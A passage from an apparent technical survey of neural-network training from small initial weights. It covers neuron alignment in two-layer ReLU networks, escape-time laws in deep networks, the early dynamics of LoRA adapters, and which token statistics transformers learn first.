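Min and colleagues calculate how long alignment takes for a narrower class of data. They study classification with labels +1 and −1, and assume that two inputs have a positive inner product if they share a label and a negative one otherwise. The separation μ is the smallest cosine similarity between any two of the vectors yₖxₖ. They initialise the weights so that |aⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖.

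Under this assumption, every yₖxₖ has a positive inner product with every non-zero D(w). When a positive neuron is on the activation boundary of an input, it therefore always turns to activate that input if the label is +1 and to deactivate it if the label is −1. It never reverses these changes, so its list of active inputs changes at most n times.

Each change takes a time of at most order 1/(k√μ), where k is the number of inputs currently active. The time is shorter for larger k because the loss in this paper is a sum over examples, so more active inputs produce a larger gradient. A neuron that starts active on all the negative examples may have to lose them one by one. The waiting times then add up to a multiple of 1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1, which is about log n. After a time of order

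log(n)/√μ,

every positive neuron is either dead or active on exactly the positive examples, and every negative neuron is dead or active on exactly the negative ones. A positive neuron that is active on at least one positive example at the start cannot die.

The leading-order equation for the directions has an error of order δn√m, and this bound holds for a time of order (1/n)·log(1/(δ√m)). For alignment to finish within that time, δ has to be at most of order

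exp(−n·log(n)/√μ)/√m.

The factor 1/√m is the usual width correction. The exponential factor is more restrictive. With 100 examples, μ = 0.25 and all unknown constants set to one, it is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

In their experiment, Min and colleagues used far larger starting weights, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10⁻⁶, so |aⱼ| and ‖wⱼ‖ were not equal. They trained 50 neurons to distinguish the MNIST digits 0 and 1, and subtracted the average image from every input, which made the data approximately satisfy the assumption. After about 2,000 steps, the neurons were closely aligned with the sum of the positive examples or the sum of the negative ones, depending on the sign of their output weight. The norms began to grow noticeably after about 3,000 steps. The alignment then weakened as the loss fell, which Min and colleagues attribute to the few pairs of images that violate the assumption.

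The network can still fit this kind of data after alignment. One cluster fits the positive examples and the other fits the negative ones, and the loss falls to zero at a rate of order 1/t. This requires only one live neuron of each sign. Each neuron of a given sign has at least a 50% chance of starting active on an example with the matching label, so with ten neurons of that sign, the probability that none does is below 0.1%.

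### Training that stops at the least-squares line

The three-point dataset, by contrast, has one extremal vector but needs two neurons to fit. Its middle target is lower than the other two, so the fitted function has to fall and then rise. After alignment, all the live positive neurons point in nearly the same direction and are active on all three inputs, so they compute a linear function on these inputs. As the neurons grow, this function approaches the least-squares line, about 0.64 − 0.06x. In the process, the neurons turn from 111° to 95° and the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.088.

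Training stops there. The residuals at the three points are 0.41, −0.57 and 0.16. To see whether any small neuron can still grow, replace the targets with these residuals in the definition of D:

- Where all three points are active, D is zero, because the line is already the best linear fit.
- In the four cones with one or two active points, w·D is positive. A small positive neuron there would grow and reduce the loss, but all of them have moved into the cluster.
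- Negative neurons shrink wherever w·D is positive, so they cannot help either.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that this happens for any three points whose inputs are within ⅙ of −1, 0 and 1 and whose targets are within ⅙ of 1, 0 and 1, provided the middle target is positive. The network converges to the least-squares predictions, and the loss stays positive, for any number of neurons and every δ below a threshold that depends only on the data. The points can vary within these ranges, so the failure does not require exactly chosen data.

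The dataset in the table lies outside the ranges, but training ended the same way. Boursier and Flammarion trained a network of 200,000 neurons with δ = 0.001 for up to two million steps, and it converged to the least-squares line.

Maennel and colleagues had noticed that training on data with only positive targets can leave a single cluster of neurons that cannot fit the data. They expected this to be an artefact of infinitely small initial weights, because with realistic weights a few small neurons would remain in the other cones and grow later. The theorem shows that in this example the problem also occurs at a non-zero δ.

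#### Infinitely wide networks

The result seems to conflict with theorems by Chizat and Bach (2018) and Wojtowytsch (2020), which show that infinitely wide two-layer networks can train to a global minimum. Boursier and Flammarion chose starting weights compatible with these theorems, so the initialisation does not explain the difference. Both proofs require the weight vectors to cover all directions throughout training, for both signs of the output weight, so that some neuron can always grow and reduce a loss that is not yet minimal.

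Chizat and Bach assume a differentiable activation, and Wojtowytsch allows the ReLU but assumes infinitely many data points. Under either assumption, the neurons' directions change continuously. The closer a neuron starts to a stationary direction, the more slowly it then leaves, so an infinitely wide network always has some neurons still near that direction.

With a ReLU and finitely many points, a cone can empty completely. In the table, the length of D jumps from zero to 0.27 at −7°. Neurons on one side of this boundary are dead, and those on the other side move away from it immediately. Within 3.1 units of time, no live positive neurons remain between −7° and 37°.

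The failure depends on the activation function and the initialisation. With a leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, no neuron is dead and some turn arbitrarily slowly. An infinitely wide network then fits the three points, and the failure returns only if δ may shrink with the width. If some neurons start with |aⱼ| < ‖wⱼ‖, their output weights can change sign during alignment, which also keeps all directions covered in this example.

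Such a start does not always help. In a second experiment, Boursier and Flammarion used 40 points from a target network with eight neurons and drew the two layers' weights independently. The neurons still pointed in all directions at the end of the early phase, but after the first group had grown, whole cones contained no neurons. The trained network was equivalent to one with five neurons and missed two small bumps in the target.

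#### Weight decay

Weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, can also lead neurons to align to a few directions. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* compared a small initialisation without decay to a large initialisation with decay on its four-point target. Both ended with two dominant groups of directions, but the network with large initialisation reached a low training loss within a few hundred updates, and its neurons clustered only much later. Without decay, the network with large initialisation fitted quickly, but its neurons never clustered.

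Training from a small initialisation can still reach a poor solution when weight decay is added. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) reports experiments in which small initialisations led to a spurious local minimum of the penalised loss, while larger ones led to the global minimum. All of these networks fitted the training data almost exactly, so the failure was much milder than in the three-point example.

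### Better predictions without a perfect fit

A network that cannot fit every training point must leave some of the noise in the data unfitted. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) studies targets of the form y = x·β + noise, where x is a d-dimensional input and β is a fixed vector.

As the number of samples n grows, each D(w) approaches its expected value, with an error of order √(d·log(n)/n) uniformly over all directions w. If the input distribution is symmetric around zero, this expected value is half the input covariance matrix times β for every w. The extremal vectors therefore gather around two opposite directions, and the network has only two clusters after alignment, however many neurons it contains.

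Their theorem shows that if n is at least of order d³·log(d) and δ is at most of order 1/d, then with high probability the network converges to a difference of two ReLU neurons. One is a least-squares fit to the examples with x·β ≥ 0, and the other to the rest. This network is nearly linear, and its expected error on new data exceeds the noise level by only about d/n. A network that fits every noisy target exactly would do worse, and in fixed dimension its excess error would not vanish as n grows.

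The proof needs restrictive assumptions. The distribution must exclude inputs nearly perpendicular to β, and every output weight must start at least twice as large as the norm of the input weights. Boursier and Flammarion dropped both conditions in their experiments, where they trained 10,000 neurons on standard normal inputs with d = 5.

| | 500 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fits all training targets | Yes | No |
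| Test error | Well above least squares | Close to least squares |
| Neurons nearly parallel to the least-squares direction | 31% | 91% |

"Nearly parallel" here means a cosine above 0.9 in absolute value. The change occurred at around 3,000 examples. With more examples than that, the few neurons that had not aligned still grew to fit individual points, so the training error was slightly lower than that of least squares and the test error was slightly higher.

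Early alignment may not be the only reason training fails to reach a perfect fit. Qiao and colleagues argued in 2024 that finite step sizes make perfect fits unstable when there are many one-dimensional samples. Boursier and Flammarion still found no perfect fit with very small steps, so step size alone does not explain their results. They also observed similar behaviour with the GELU, a smooth activation for which cones cannot empty in the same way. This suggests that finite width or very slow growth of the remaining neurons can also prevent a perfect fit. Other researchers have reported a similar change from memorising to generalising in diffusion models, which generate images, and in transformers that learn regression tasks from examples in their input. Boursier and Flammarion leave open whether early alignment, step size or something else causes that change.

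## Deep networks in which only some layers or adapters start small

A deep network's output starts near zero even if only a few of its layers have small initial weights. The time before the loss starts to fall then depends on the number of those layers, r, rather than the total depth, L. The same rule applies to fine-tuning methods that add a product of two small matrices to a large trained network.

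### The critical-depth escape law

Take the linear chain f(x) = w₁w₂…w_L·x, in which r of the weights start small and equal to w. Let p be the product of the other weights, which hardly moves at first. If x² averages one and Γ is the correlation between input and target, then

dw/dt = p(Γ − pwʳ)wʳ⁻¹.

Near zero, this equation reduces to the scalar growth law derived earlier, with r in place of L and pΓ in place of Γ. When r = 1, the right-hand side is close to pΓ from the start, so there is no plateau.

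Rawal and DeWeese prove that the same law holds for deep nonlinear networks whose first r layers start small, and they call r the critical depth. Let v again be the average of yx, and let Γ be the length of v. The time until the small layers reach a fixed size is as follows.

| Small layers | Escape time, up to a constant | Effect of dividing δ by ten |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 1/Γ | None |
| r = 2 | log(1/δ)/Γ | Adds a fixed amount |
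| r ≥ 3 | δ^−(r−2)/Γ | Multiplies the time by 10^(r−2) |

The total depth, width and activation affect only the constant. The early phase therefore lasts for a time of order log(1/δ) in a 20-layer network with two small layers, and of order 1/δ² in a four-layer network with four small layers.

The position of the small weights makes no difference in the linear chain, but it matters in the nonlinear network. There the small layers come first, so every activation receives small inputs and acts almost linearly. A small last layer would not make the activations before it act this way.

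### Approximate balance between layers

The chain calculation assumes that the small weights stay equal. Gradient flow nearly guarantees this in linear and ReLU networks, because it keeps ‖W_{ℓ+1}‖² − ‖W_ℓ‖² constant for neighbouring layers, just as it keeps a² − b² constant in abx. Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If two neighbouring layers start at order δ, their squared norms always differ by order δ², so when one layer's norm has grown to 0.1, the other's is close to 0.1 too.

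This conservation law comes from a symmetry. The rate at which ‖W_ℓ‖² changes depends only on how the loss responds when W_ℓ is multiplied by 1 + s for a small s. Rescaling W_ℓ multiplies the input z of the next activation, and rescaling W_{ℓ+1} multiplies that activation's output. For a ReLU, the two changes have the same effect. For a smooth activation, the effects on the output differ by s times

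zσ′(z) − σ(z).

Rawal and DeWeese turn this into an exact identity that holds for any smooth activation and any differentiable loss. Each neuron contributes the product of zσ′(z) − σ(z) and the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's output. The difference in squared norms changes at a rate equal to twice the sum of these products over the layer's neurons, averaged over the data.

For tanh, zσ′(z) − σ(z) is about −⅔z³. At z = 0.01, the size of that difference is about 1/15,000 of the neuron's output, so the layers stay almost balanced while the signals are small. A matrix version of the identity, which compares W_{ℓ+1}ᵀW_{ℓ+1} with W_ℓW_ℓᵀ, also controls directions. This ensures that each small layer amplifies the signal from the layer before it.

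### Feedback between gain and overlap

Let g be the gain of the first layer, meaning the factor by which W₁ stretches a unit vector along v. Let λ be the overlap between the network's output and the linear part of the target. In the chain, g = w and λ = pwʳ, and the growth law gives

d(g²)/dt ≈ 2Γλ,  dλ/dt ≈ rp²Γ·g^(2r−2).

As the overlap and the first layer grow, each makes the other grow faster. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives λ² ≈ p²g^(2r), up to a constant set by the initial values. Substituting this into the first equation gives dg/dt ≈ pΓgʳ⁻¹.

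In a full network, weights could in principle grow in directions that later layers do not pass on. Rawal and DeWeese exclude this by proving both relations up to constants, which yields

λ² ≥ λ(0)² + c·(g^(2r) − g(0)^(2r))

for some positive c. The first layer therefore cannot grow far without a matching rise in the overlap. The proof uses a stopping-time argument like those for shallow networks, applied to rough bounds on all layers at once.

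When the gains of the small layers reach a threshold h, the large layers have moved by at most order h², so they are still close to their starting values. The small layers have moved by order h, which is comparable to their norm, so they have learned new directions even though the activations still act linearly.

### Conditions and tests

The theorem requires a smooth activation with σ(0) = 0 and a positive slope at zero. Tanh, GELU and SiLU meet these conditions, but ReLU does not. The theorem covers single-output networks trained by gradient flow on the squared loss, with inputs that have mean zero and no heavy tails. The correlation Γ must be positive.

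The overlap must also start positive and be at least a constant times δʳ. Reversing the sign of the last layer reverses the sign of the overlap, so a symmetric random draw fails this condition at least half the time. In abx and abcx, almost all starts that fail it still escape after a wait of the same order, but the theorem does not cover them. For tanh networks with d uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the proof also requires the threshold h to be at most of order 1/d, so the guarantee ends earlier when there are many inputs.

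Rawal and DeWeese tested the law for r = 1 to 6. For each r, they fitted the unknown constant at the smallest δ and then predicted the escape times at the other, held-out scales. The predictions agreed closely with gradient flow in finite-width networks across 12 random starts. In a separate test with r = 4, the fitted constant rose as δ approached the threshold, by about 1% when δ increased from 0.12h to 0.27h and by nearly 10% at 0.6h. The results were almost the same for tanh, GELU and SiLU.

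The experiments also used images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, where Γ comes directly from the training set. With artificial targets, a single calibration run on MNIST was enough to predict the escape times at other scales, for other targets and on CIFAR-10. Targets built from the class labels needed one separate calibration run. The predictions held under gradient flow, ordinary gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent.

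### Several features leave the saddle together

Many targets combine several features. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance one, and y = β₁σ(e₁·x) + β₂σ(e₂·x), where e₁ and e₂ are unit vectors. The average of yx is then proportional to β₁e₁ + β₂e₂, so the escape time depends on the features only through this vector sum.

When β₁ = β₂ and the angle between the features is θ, Γ is proportional to 2cos(θ/2). Widening the angle from 90 to 170 degrees therefore makes the wait about eight times longer, even though neither feature is weaker. Across 18 conditions, predictions based on Γ were off by 0.8% on average. Predictions based on the strongest feature alone were off by 38%, and those that added the strengths but ignored the angle were off by 49%.

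The vector sum also determines what the network learns first. Because the output is a single number, the early network is close to a linear function of x that grows along v. Its correlation with each feature grows in proportion to eₖ·v, so the ratios between these correlations stay fixed. For β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0.5 and an angle of 60 degrees between the two features, the ratio of the second correlation to the first is 0.8. This exceeds β₂/β₁ = 0.5 because growth along one feature also increases the correlation with the other.

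In a simulation with three features, Rawal and DeWeese predicted the growth curves of two from the curve of the third, without fitting anything to those two. This joint escape differs from the staged learning of linear networks with several outputs. It also concerns only the linear part of each feature, and the nonlinear parts may still emerge later, one after another.

Correlated or unequally scaled inputs change the direction of growth. If two uncorrelated inputs have variances 1 and 0.25 and the linear part of the target weights them equally, v points 14 degrees from the first input's axis instead of 45. Growth along this direction can remove at most 89% of the linear part of the loss, so the weights must change direction later to remove the rest.

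### Escape directions in deep ReLU networks

The ReLU has no Taylor series at zero, so deep ReLU networks need a different analysis. Bantzis and colleagues consider the case where all L layers start small. They define an escape direction as a stationary point of the correlation function N on the sphere of radius √L at which N is positive. Such a point ρ satisfies

∇N(ρ) = sρ, with s > 0.

Weights that start at cρ keep the direction ρ, and their scale c changes according to dc/dt = s·cᴸ⁻¹, so s is called the escape speed. In a two-layer linear network, the escape directions are eigenvectors of the loss's Hessian at the origin. In deeper networks that Hessian is zero, but escape directions play a similar role to those eigenvectors.

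The main theorem concerns the fastest escape direction. Let R be the norm of all the inputs times the norm of all the targets, divided by the top escape speed, and let C = R·√(2 log R). In layer ℓ, for every ℓ above C², the share of the squared singular values that does not belong to the largest one is at most

8C/(√ℓ − C).

The weight matrices are therefore closer to rank one in layers nearer the output. The same bound applies to the matrix of each layer's activations on the training set. It also applies to the relative change that the ReLU makes to its inputs, so deeper layers are closer to linear. Since the top speed never decreases when layers are added, C does not grow with depth.

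The proof limits the total norm of the weights to √L, so the norms of the layers multiply to at most one. Each layer can pass on at most its own norm times the largest singular value of the activations it receives, so signal is lost when those activations are spread over several singular values. In a direction with speed s, the signal can shrink by only a limited factor over the whole network, so most layers of a deep network must be close to rank one. In the fastest direction, once one layer's activations are nearly rank one, all later layers must be as well.

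A solution can be faster when an early layer has rank above one. Bantzis and colleagues train a three-layer network on eight points spaced evenly around a circle, with targets alternating between +1 and −1. If all the weight matrices have rank one, the network can compute only a single neuron. A neuron aimed at one point also responds to its two neighbours, which have the opposite target, and this limits the speed to √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. If the first matrix has rank two, the network can compute ¼·max(|x₁| − |x₂|, 0). This function is positive only at two opposite points with the same target, and it reaches speed 0.5. In experiments that kept the norm fixed, wider networks found such faster solutions more often.

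The bound is also weak at practical depths. In this example, R = 16 at speed 0.5, so C is about 38, and the bound on the share falls below one only after about 115,000 layers. Even R = 2 would require about 450 layers. Bantzis and colleagues summarise the theorem as a gap of at least ℓ^(1/4) between the largest singular value and the others, which leaves out the constant C.

Their experiment gives better evidence for ordinary depths. They trained a six-layer network with 1,000 neurons per hidden layer on MNIST, starting from weights with standard deviation 0.001. After the first drop in the loss, one singular value dominated in every layer, most clearly in layers four to six. It is not known whether training generally finds the fastest direction. Finding it is NP-hard even for shallow networks, so in the worst case it may take exponentially many neurons.

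### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a new task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a large weight matrix W₀ and adds a trainable product:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096 and the adapter has rank k = 8, then A is 8 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 8, so training adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 17 million. Usually A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so the adapter doesn't change the model's output at first.

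#### The first update

Let G be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix W at the start, which is the direction that ordinary fine-tuning would take. By the chain rule, the negative gradients for the factors are GAᵀ for B and BᵀG for A. Since B₀ = 0, the first step of size η leaves A unchanged and gives

B₁ = ηGA₀ᵀ.

Splitting G into its singular pieces sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ turns this into

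B₁ = η·(s₁u₁(A₀v₁)ᵀ + s₂u₂(A₀v₂)ᵀ + …).

Every column of B₁ is therefore a combination of the vectors uᵢ, and directions with larger singular values receive more weight. *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently* (Zhang, Liu and Chen, 2025) studies a linear model whose new task requires changing W₀ by a matrix Δ of rank r*. In this model G also has rank r*, so B₁ lies in the subspace of the top r* singular directions. Every later gradient for B is also a combination of these directions, so B never leaves that subspace.

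In a large network G usually has many non-zero singular values. The first update then favours the top directions without being confined to them.

#### Alignment of the other factor

The matrix A starts in random directions and has to turn. While BA is negligible, the two factors follow the equations of a two-layer linear network with G as its correlation matrix, so

Avᵢ = A₀vᵢ·cosh(sᵢt),  Bᵀuᵢ = A₀vᵢ·sinh(sᵢt).

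The components of A outside the singular directions of G stay at their initial values. A has aligned once its growing components are much larger than these fixed ones, and this has to happen before BA is large enough to change the gradient.

The initial scale of A determines whether there is enough time. A common default draws the entries of A uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. With d = 4,096 and k = 8, each row has norm 0.58, but its component along a given vᵢ is typically only 1/64 of that. This component has to grow 64-fold to match the rest of A, by which time the corresponding part of BA has size about 2.7. If the task only requires a change of size 0.1, the model will have fitted it long before then. Making A₀ a hundred times smaller reduces the 2.7 to 0.0003, which leaves ample time. In the escape law, a small A₀ resembles the case r = 2, where the wait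 is logarithmic, while an A₀ of ordinary size is closer to r = 1.

Zhang, Liu and Chen prove a corresponding bound. Suppose that k is at least 2r*, the entries of A₀ have standard deviation α, and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of G. To bring the angle between A and the top singular subspace of G down to order θ, it is enough that α is at most of order

θ^(3κ/2)·d^(−3κ/4 − 1/2)·√‖G‖.

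The number of steps then grows like log(√d/θ) and, when the step size is small, is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero singular value of G. With d = 1,024, θ = 0.1, ‖G‖ = 1 and all constants set to one, the limit on α is about 5 × 10⁻⁶ for κ = 1 and 10⁻⁹ for κ = 2, compared with a default α of 0.018. The proof extends Stöger and Soltanolkotabi's method, and κ appears in the exponent for the same reason as in their condition. In simulations, a smaller α gave better alignment and lower error but slower convergence, and a larger d made alignment worse.

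#### Adapters in two layers

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trained two-layer linear network W₂W₁ with an adapter on each layer. The new task adds a rank-one term σuvᵀ to the target, where u and v are a pair of singular vectors that the trained network already uses. W₁ and W₂ scale this direction by σ₁ and σ₂. While the adapters are near zero, the one on W₁ grows at rate σσ₂ and the one on W₂ at rate σσ₁, because each adapter's gradient passes through the other layer.

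If σ₂ is larger, the adapter on W₁ outgrows the one on W₂. Let ω = σ₁/σ₂ be the ratio, which must be below one. At the end of the early phase, the squared cosine between the main direction of the leading adapter and its target direction is at least

1 − c·α^((1+ω)/(3+ω)).

The exponent lies between ⅓ and ½, so reducing α tenfold tightens the bound on misalignment by a factor of two to three. The phase lasts on the order of log(1/α)/(σσ₂). The loss then falls exponentially to a level bounded by a positive power of α.

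In their simulations of this model, with α between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, smaller starts took longer to align but aligned better and reached a lower final loss, as predicted. They also fine-tuned the last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Reducing the standard deviation of A's entries from 1 to 0.025 lowered both the training and the evaluation loss, and the adapter aligned within the first hundred steps. The default standard deviation for a layer with 2,048 inputs is about 0.013, so this experiment compares large starts with nearly ordinary ones and does not test very small ones.

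#### Starting in the right subspace

If alignment only finds the singular directions of G, an algorithm can compute them in advance. Zhang, Liu and Chen build A₀ and B₀ from the top singular vectors of G. In their linear model with enough data, this initialisation, suitably scaled, recovers Δ before the adapter is trained, with an error of at most half the smallest non-zero singular value of Δ.

Their practical method, LoRA-One, combines a similar start with rescaled gradients. With the language model Llama 2 7B at rank 8, it scored 6.9 percentage points higher than ordinary LoRA on school mathematics problems and 5.4 points higher on a programming test. Rescaling contributes to these gains, so they do not measure the benefit of alignment alone. The choice of learning rate can also materially affect comparisons between LoRA methods, according to *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*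 (2026).

Xu and colleagues construct a similar start from the target matrix and reach a loss at the limit of numerical precision. In practice the target matrix is unknown, as the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out, and the first gradient only estimates the directions that matrix would give. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) argues that this estimate is biased because the weights soon move away from W₀, and instead averages gradients over a short period of training. Its example is the loss ½‖W − W*‖², for which the first gradient already has exactly the right singular directions. The argument therefore applies only to losses whose gradients change singular directions as the weights move.

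The pre-trained weights can also slow the adapter down. In *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026), the target depends on a single direction, and μ measures how well the pre-trained weights already align with it. In a simulation with a cubic activation, the escape took much longer at μ = 0.325 than at any of the other six values tested between 0.1 and 0.9, so more alignment before fine-tuning does not always make the escape faster.

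#### Measurements in language models

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, tracked rank-16 adapters in eight Llama and Qwen models during training on mathematics problems. They measured the effective rank of BA, which is 1 if one singular value dominates and 16 if all are equal. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the effective rank fell at every learning rate. Under supervised training on worked solutions, the effective rank fell at the lowest and highest learning rates, but at intermediate rates it began to rise after about 25 steps. The intermediate rates gave the best results for the models that benefited from supervised training.

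The subspaces also kept rotating. The column space of B generally rotated more than the row space of A when B started at zero, and less when A started at zero. This fits the estimate that a factor with an ordinary random start mostly keeps its initial directions. But the continued rotation of B departs from the linear model, in which B stays in a fixed subspace.

To find out why the two kinds of training differ, Liu and colleagues changed one part of the training method at a time. Training on the model's own correct answers behaved like supervised training. Once they subtracted the average reward over all answers to the same question, the effective rank fell at every learning rate. How concentrated an adapter becomes therefore depends on the training objective and the learning rate as well as on the initial scale.

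## Transformers: which statistics of text enter the weights first

Low-rank adapters modify language models after their main training. Counting small factors also lets us predict which statistics of the text the weights pick up first during the main training.

Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It has query, key and value matrices in its attention layers, embeddings that give each token a vector, and an output matrix that turns the final vector at each position into a score for every possible next token. The softmax in each attention layer produces attention weights that sum to one.

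Most transformers also have feed-forward layers, which apply a small neural network at each position, and residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. When all the weights are near zero, the model spreads attention evenly over the preceding positions and gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability close to 1/V.

### Growth rates in an attention-only model

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) analyses a transformer with residual connections but no feed-forward layers. Each token is a fixed one-hot vector, so there are no embeddings to train. Each layer uses a single matrix in place of the product of query and key weights, and also learns a score for every distance between two positions.

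Suppose that all weights start at zero, and let τ be the number of steps times the learning rate. The factors in each gradient determine how fast the weights grow:

- The residual connections carry each token's vector straight to the output matrix. The gradient of this matrix therefore contains no other weights, and the matrix grows like τ.
- The error signal for a value matrix passes through the output matrix, so its gradient is proportional to τ and the value matrix grows like τ²/2.
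- Attention affects the output only through the value and output matrices. The gradient of the attention weights is proportional to τ × τ²/2, so they grow like τ⁴/8.

At τ = 0.01, these factors are 0.01, 0.00005 and about 10⁻⁹. The first step changes only the output matrix, the second also changes the value matrices, and the third also changes the attention weights. The shortest path from input to output contains only one small matrix, so zero is not a saddle and there is no initial plateau, as in a deep network with one small layer.

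#### The statistics in each matrix

The output matrix is approximately τB, where

Bᵢⱼ = P(i)·(P(j | i) − 1/V).

Here P(i) is the frequency of token i and P(j | i) is the probability that j comes directly after it. The matrix B therefore holds statistics of adjacent token pairs, or bigrams. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the strongest entries for "red" include "ball", "car" and "dress". The factor P(i) slows learning for rare tokens. If two tokens predict what follows equally well but one is ten times rarer, the rarer token's entries grow ten times more slowly.

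Each value matrix is approximately (τ²/2)·ΦᵀBᵀ, where Φᵢⱼ measures how often token j appears anywhere before token i, compared with a baseline. For "fish", the strongest entries include "pond", "lake" and "water". Multiplying the value matrix by the output matrix gives a multiple of ΦᵀBᵀB, and the factor BᵀB links tokens that follow similar words, such as "happy" and "sad". Attending to "pond" therefore raises the scores of "fish" and of words that occur in similar places.

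The attention weights are approximately (τ⁴/8)·Q. To construct Q, Im and colleagues use the map ΦᵀBᵀB to score how well each earlier token predicts the actual next token. They centre these scores and average them for each pair of current and earlier tokens. Attention thus shifts towards earlier tokens that tend to help predict what follows the current one. To leading order, every layer learns the same matrices.

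### The error bounds and their time window

For sequences of length T and a network of L layers, the theorem covers

τ ≤ min(5/(8√T), 1/(12L)).

With T = 1,024 and three layers, the limit is about 0.02. If training starts from zero, the learning rate can be arbitrarily small, so the limit does not restrict the number of steps. For a random Gaussian start, the theorem also requires a learning rate of at least 1/T, which allows at most 20 steps. The random start must also be tiny, with a norm of at most about 10⁻¹² for each matrix at the smallest permitted learning rate.

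The table compares each error bound with the term it bounds, using the square root of the sum of squared entries as the norm. The leading terms for values and attention are approximations for many small steps.

| Weights | Leading term | Error bound | Bound is below the term if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | τB | 3τ² | τ < ‖B‖/3 |
| Value | (τ²/2)·ΦᵀBᵀ | 12τ³ | τ < ‖ΦᵀBᵀ‖/24 |
| Attention | (τ⁴/8)·Q | 13Tτ⁵ | τ < ‖Q‖/(104T) |

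The bound for the output matrix is informative for part of the window. In a text made up of 1,000 equally common bigrams, ‖B‖ would be about 0.03, and the bound would stay below the leading term until τ ≈ 0.01.

If the value matrices start at zero, their bound is informative early enough in training. If they start from Gaussian values, the theorem requires a learning rate of at least 1/T, and the bound can then be informative only if ‖ΦᵀBᵀ‖ exceeds 96/T, which is 0.094 for T = 1,024. But if no token makes up more than 5% of the text and no bigram more than 1%, this norm is at most about 0.022, too small to meet this condition.

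The attention bound is weaker still. The definitions imply that ‖Q‖ is at most one, so for T = 1,024 the bound is below the leading term only if τ is less than about 0.00001, or one two-thousandth of the window. From a Gaussian start, the bound is more than a thousand times larger than the leading term at every step the theorem covers. Attention weights that stayed at exactly zero would also satisfy the bound. The scores for distances between positions have the same problem. The theorem therefore supports the bigram result much better than the attention formula, which relies on experiments for support.

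### Agreement with trained weights

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model of this kind on TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words and sequences of 200 tokens. For these dimensions, the theorem's window ends at τ ≈ 0.028, which is five steps at a learning rate of 0.005. One pass through the data (an epoch) took 32 steps, so every measurement at the end of an epoch lies outside the window.

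Over 100 epochs, the cosine similarity between predicted and trained weights never fell below 0.998 for any type of matrix, even though τ had reached 16 by the end, almost 600 times the theorem's limit. At a learning rate of 0.05, a single step exceeds the limit, yet all similarities were at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. Over those 100 epochs, the loss fell from 8.00, the value for uniform guessing, to 5.35.

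The agreement probably lasts this long partly because the probabilities in B are small. A bigram that makes up 0.1% of the text has a score of only about 0.016 at τ = 16, so the predictions are still close to uniform. The proof has to cover much larger entries. However, cosine similarity ignores length, so these measurements do not test whether the matrices grow like τ, τ²/2 and τ⁴/8.

A further experiment removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time in the model trained at the higher learning rate. The loss rose from 5.35 to 8.29 when the component was removed from the output matrix, to between 6.2 and 6.5 when it was removed from a value matrix, and by at most 0.012 when it was removed from an attention matrix. The attention weights had the predicted direction but contributed very little to the model's predictions.

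Im and colleagues also examined Pythia-1.4B, a language model with feed-forward layers and several attention heads per layer, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. Because its weights are not tables indexed by token, they compared the theory's predictions with the similarities between tokens that each layer produced. Early in training, the two agreed strongly in every layer for the token representations, and in every layer except the first for attention. The agreement later weakened, starting in the earlier layers. The heads also came to differ from one another, fastest in a middle layer. The theory cannot describe these differences because it has only one attention matrix per layer.

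### Token embeddings and the Context Staircase

Trainable embeddings add another small factor for every token involved in a prediction. Yao and colleagues first study a network that sums the embeddings of all tokens in a sequence, applies an activation and multiplies the result by an output matrix. The embeddings change in an order they call the Context Staircase. At first, the embeddings reflect how each token on its own relates to the label. Later they also reflect relationships that involve one context token, then two.

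A sequence of two tokens, α and β, with label ν shows where this order comes from. Let e_α and e_β be the embeddings, let u_ν be the output vector of the label, and take the activation σ(z) = z + cz². The label then pushes e_α in the direction

σ′(e_α + e_β) ⊙ u_ν = u_ν + 2c·e_α ⊙ u_ν + 2c·e_β ⊙ u_ν,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Averaged over all examples that contain α, the first two terms depend only on how often each label occurs with α. The third depends on how often each label occurs with α and β together, and it contains the additional small factor e_β.

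In longer sequences, a statistic with m context tokens needs m such factors. If the weights have standard deviation d^(−γ), where d is the embedding dimension, the statistic's contribution is initially multiplied by about d^(−mγ). For d = 128 and γ = 0.8, this multiplier is about 2% for one context token and 0.04% for two.

#### Addition and modular addition

In one experiment, the network learned to add two numbers from 1 to 40. If one number is a, the label, which is their sum, is equally likely to be anything from a + 1 to a + 40. The cosine similarity between the label distributions of a and b is therefore 1 − |a − b|/40, which falls steadily as a and b get further apart. After 100 epochs, the embeddings lay in numerical order along a smooth curve.

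By epoch 1,100, the odd and even numbers had also separated. The statistic with one context token contains this pattern. If each possible second number counts as +1 when it is even and −1 when it is odd, the similarity between a and b becomes

(−1)^(a−b)·(1 − |a − b|/40).

Neighbouring numbers are then almost opposite to each other, while numbers two apart are similar.

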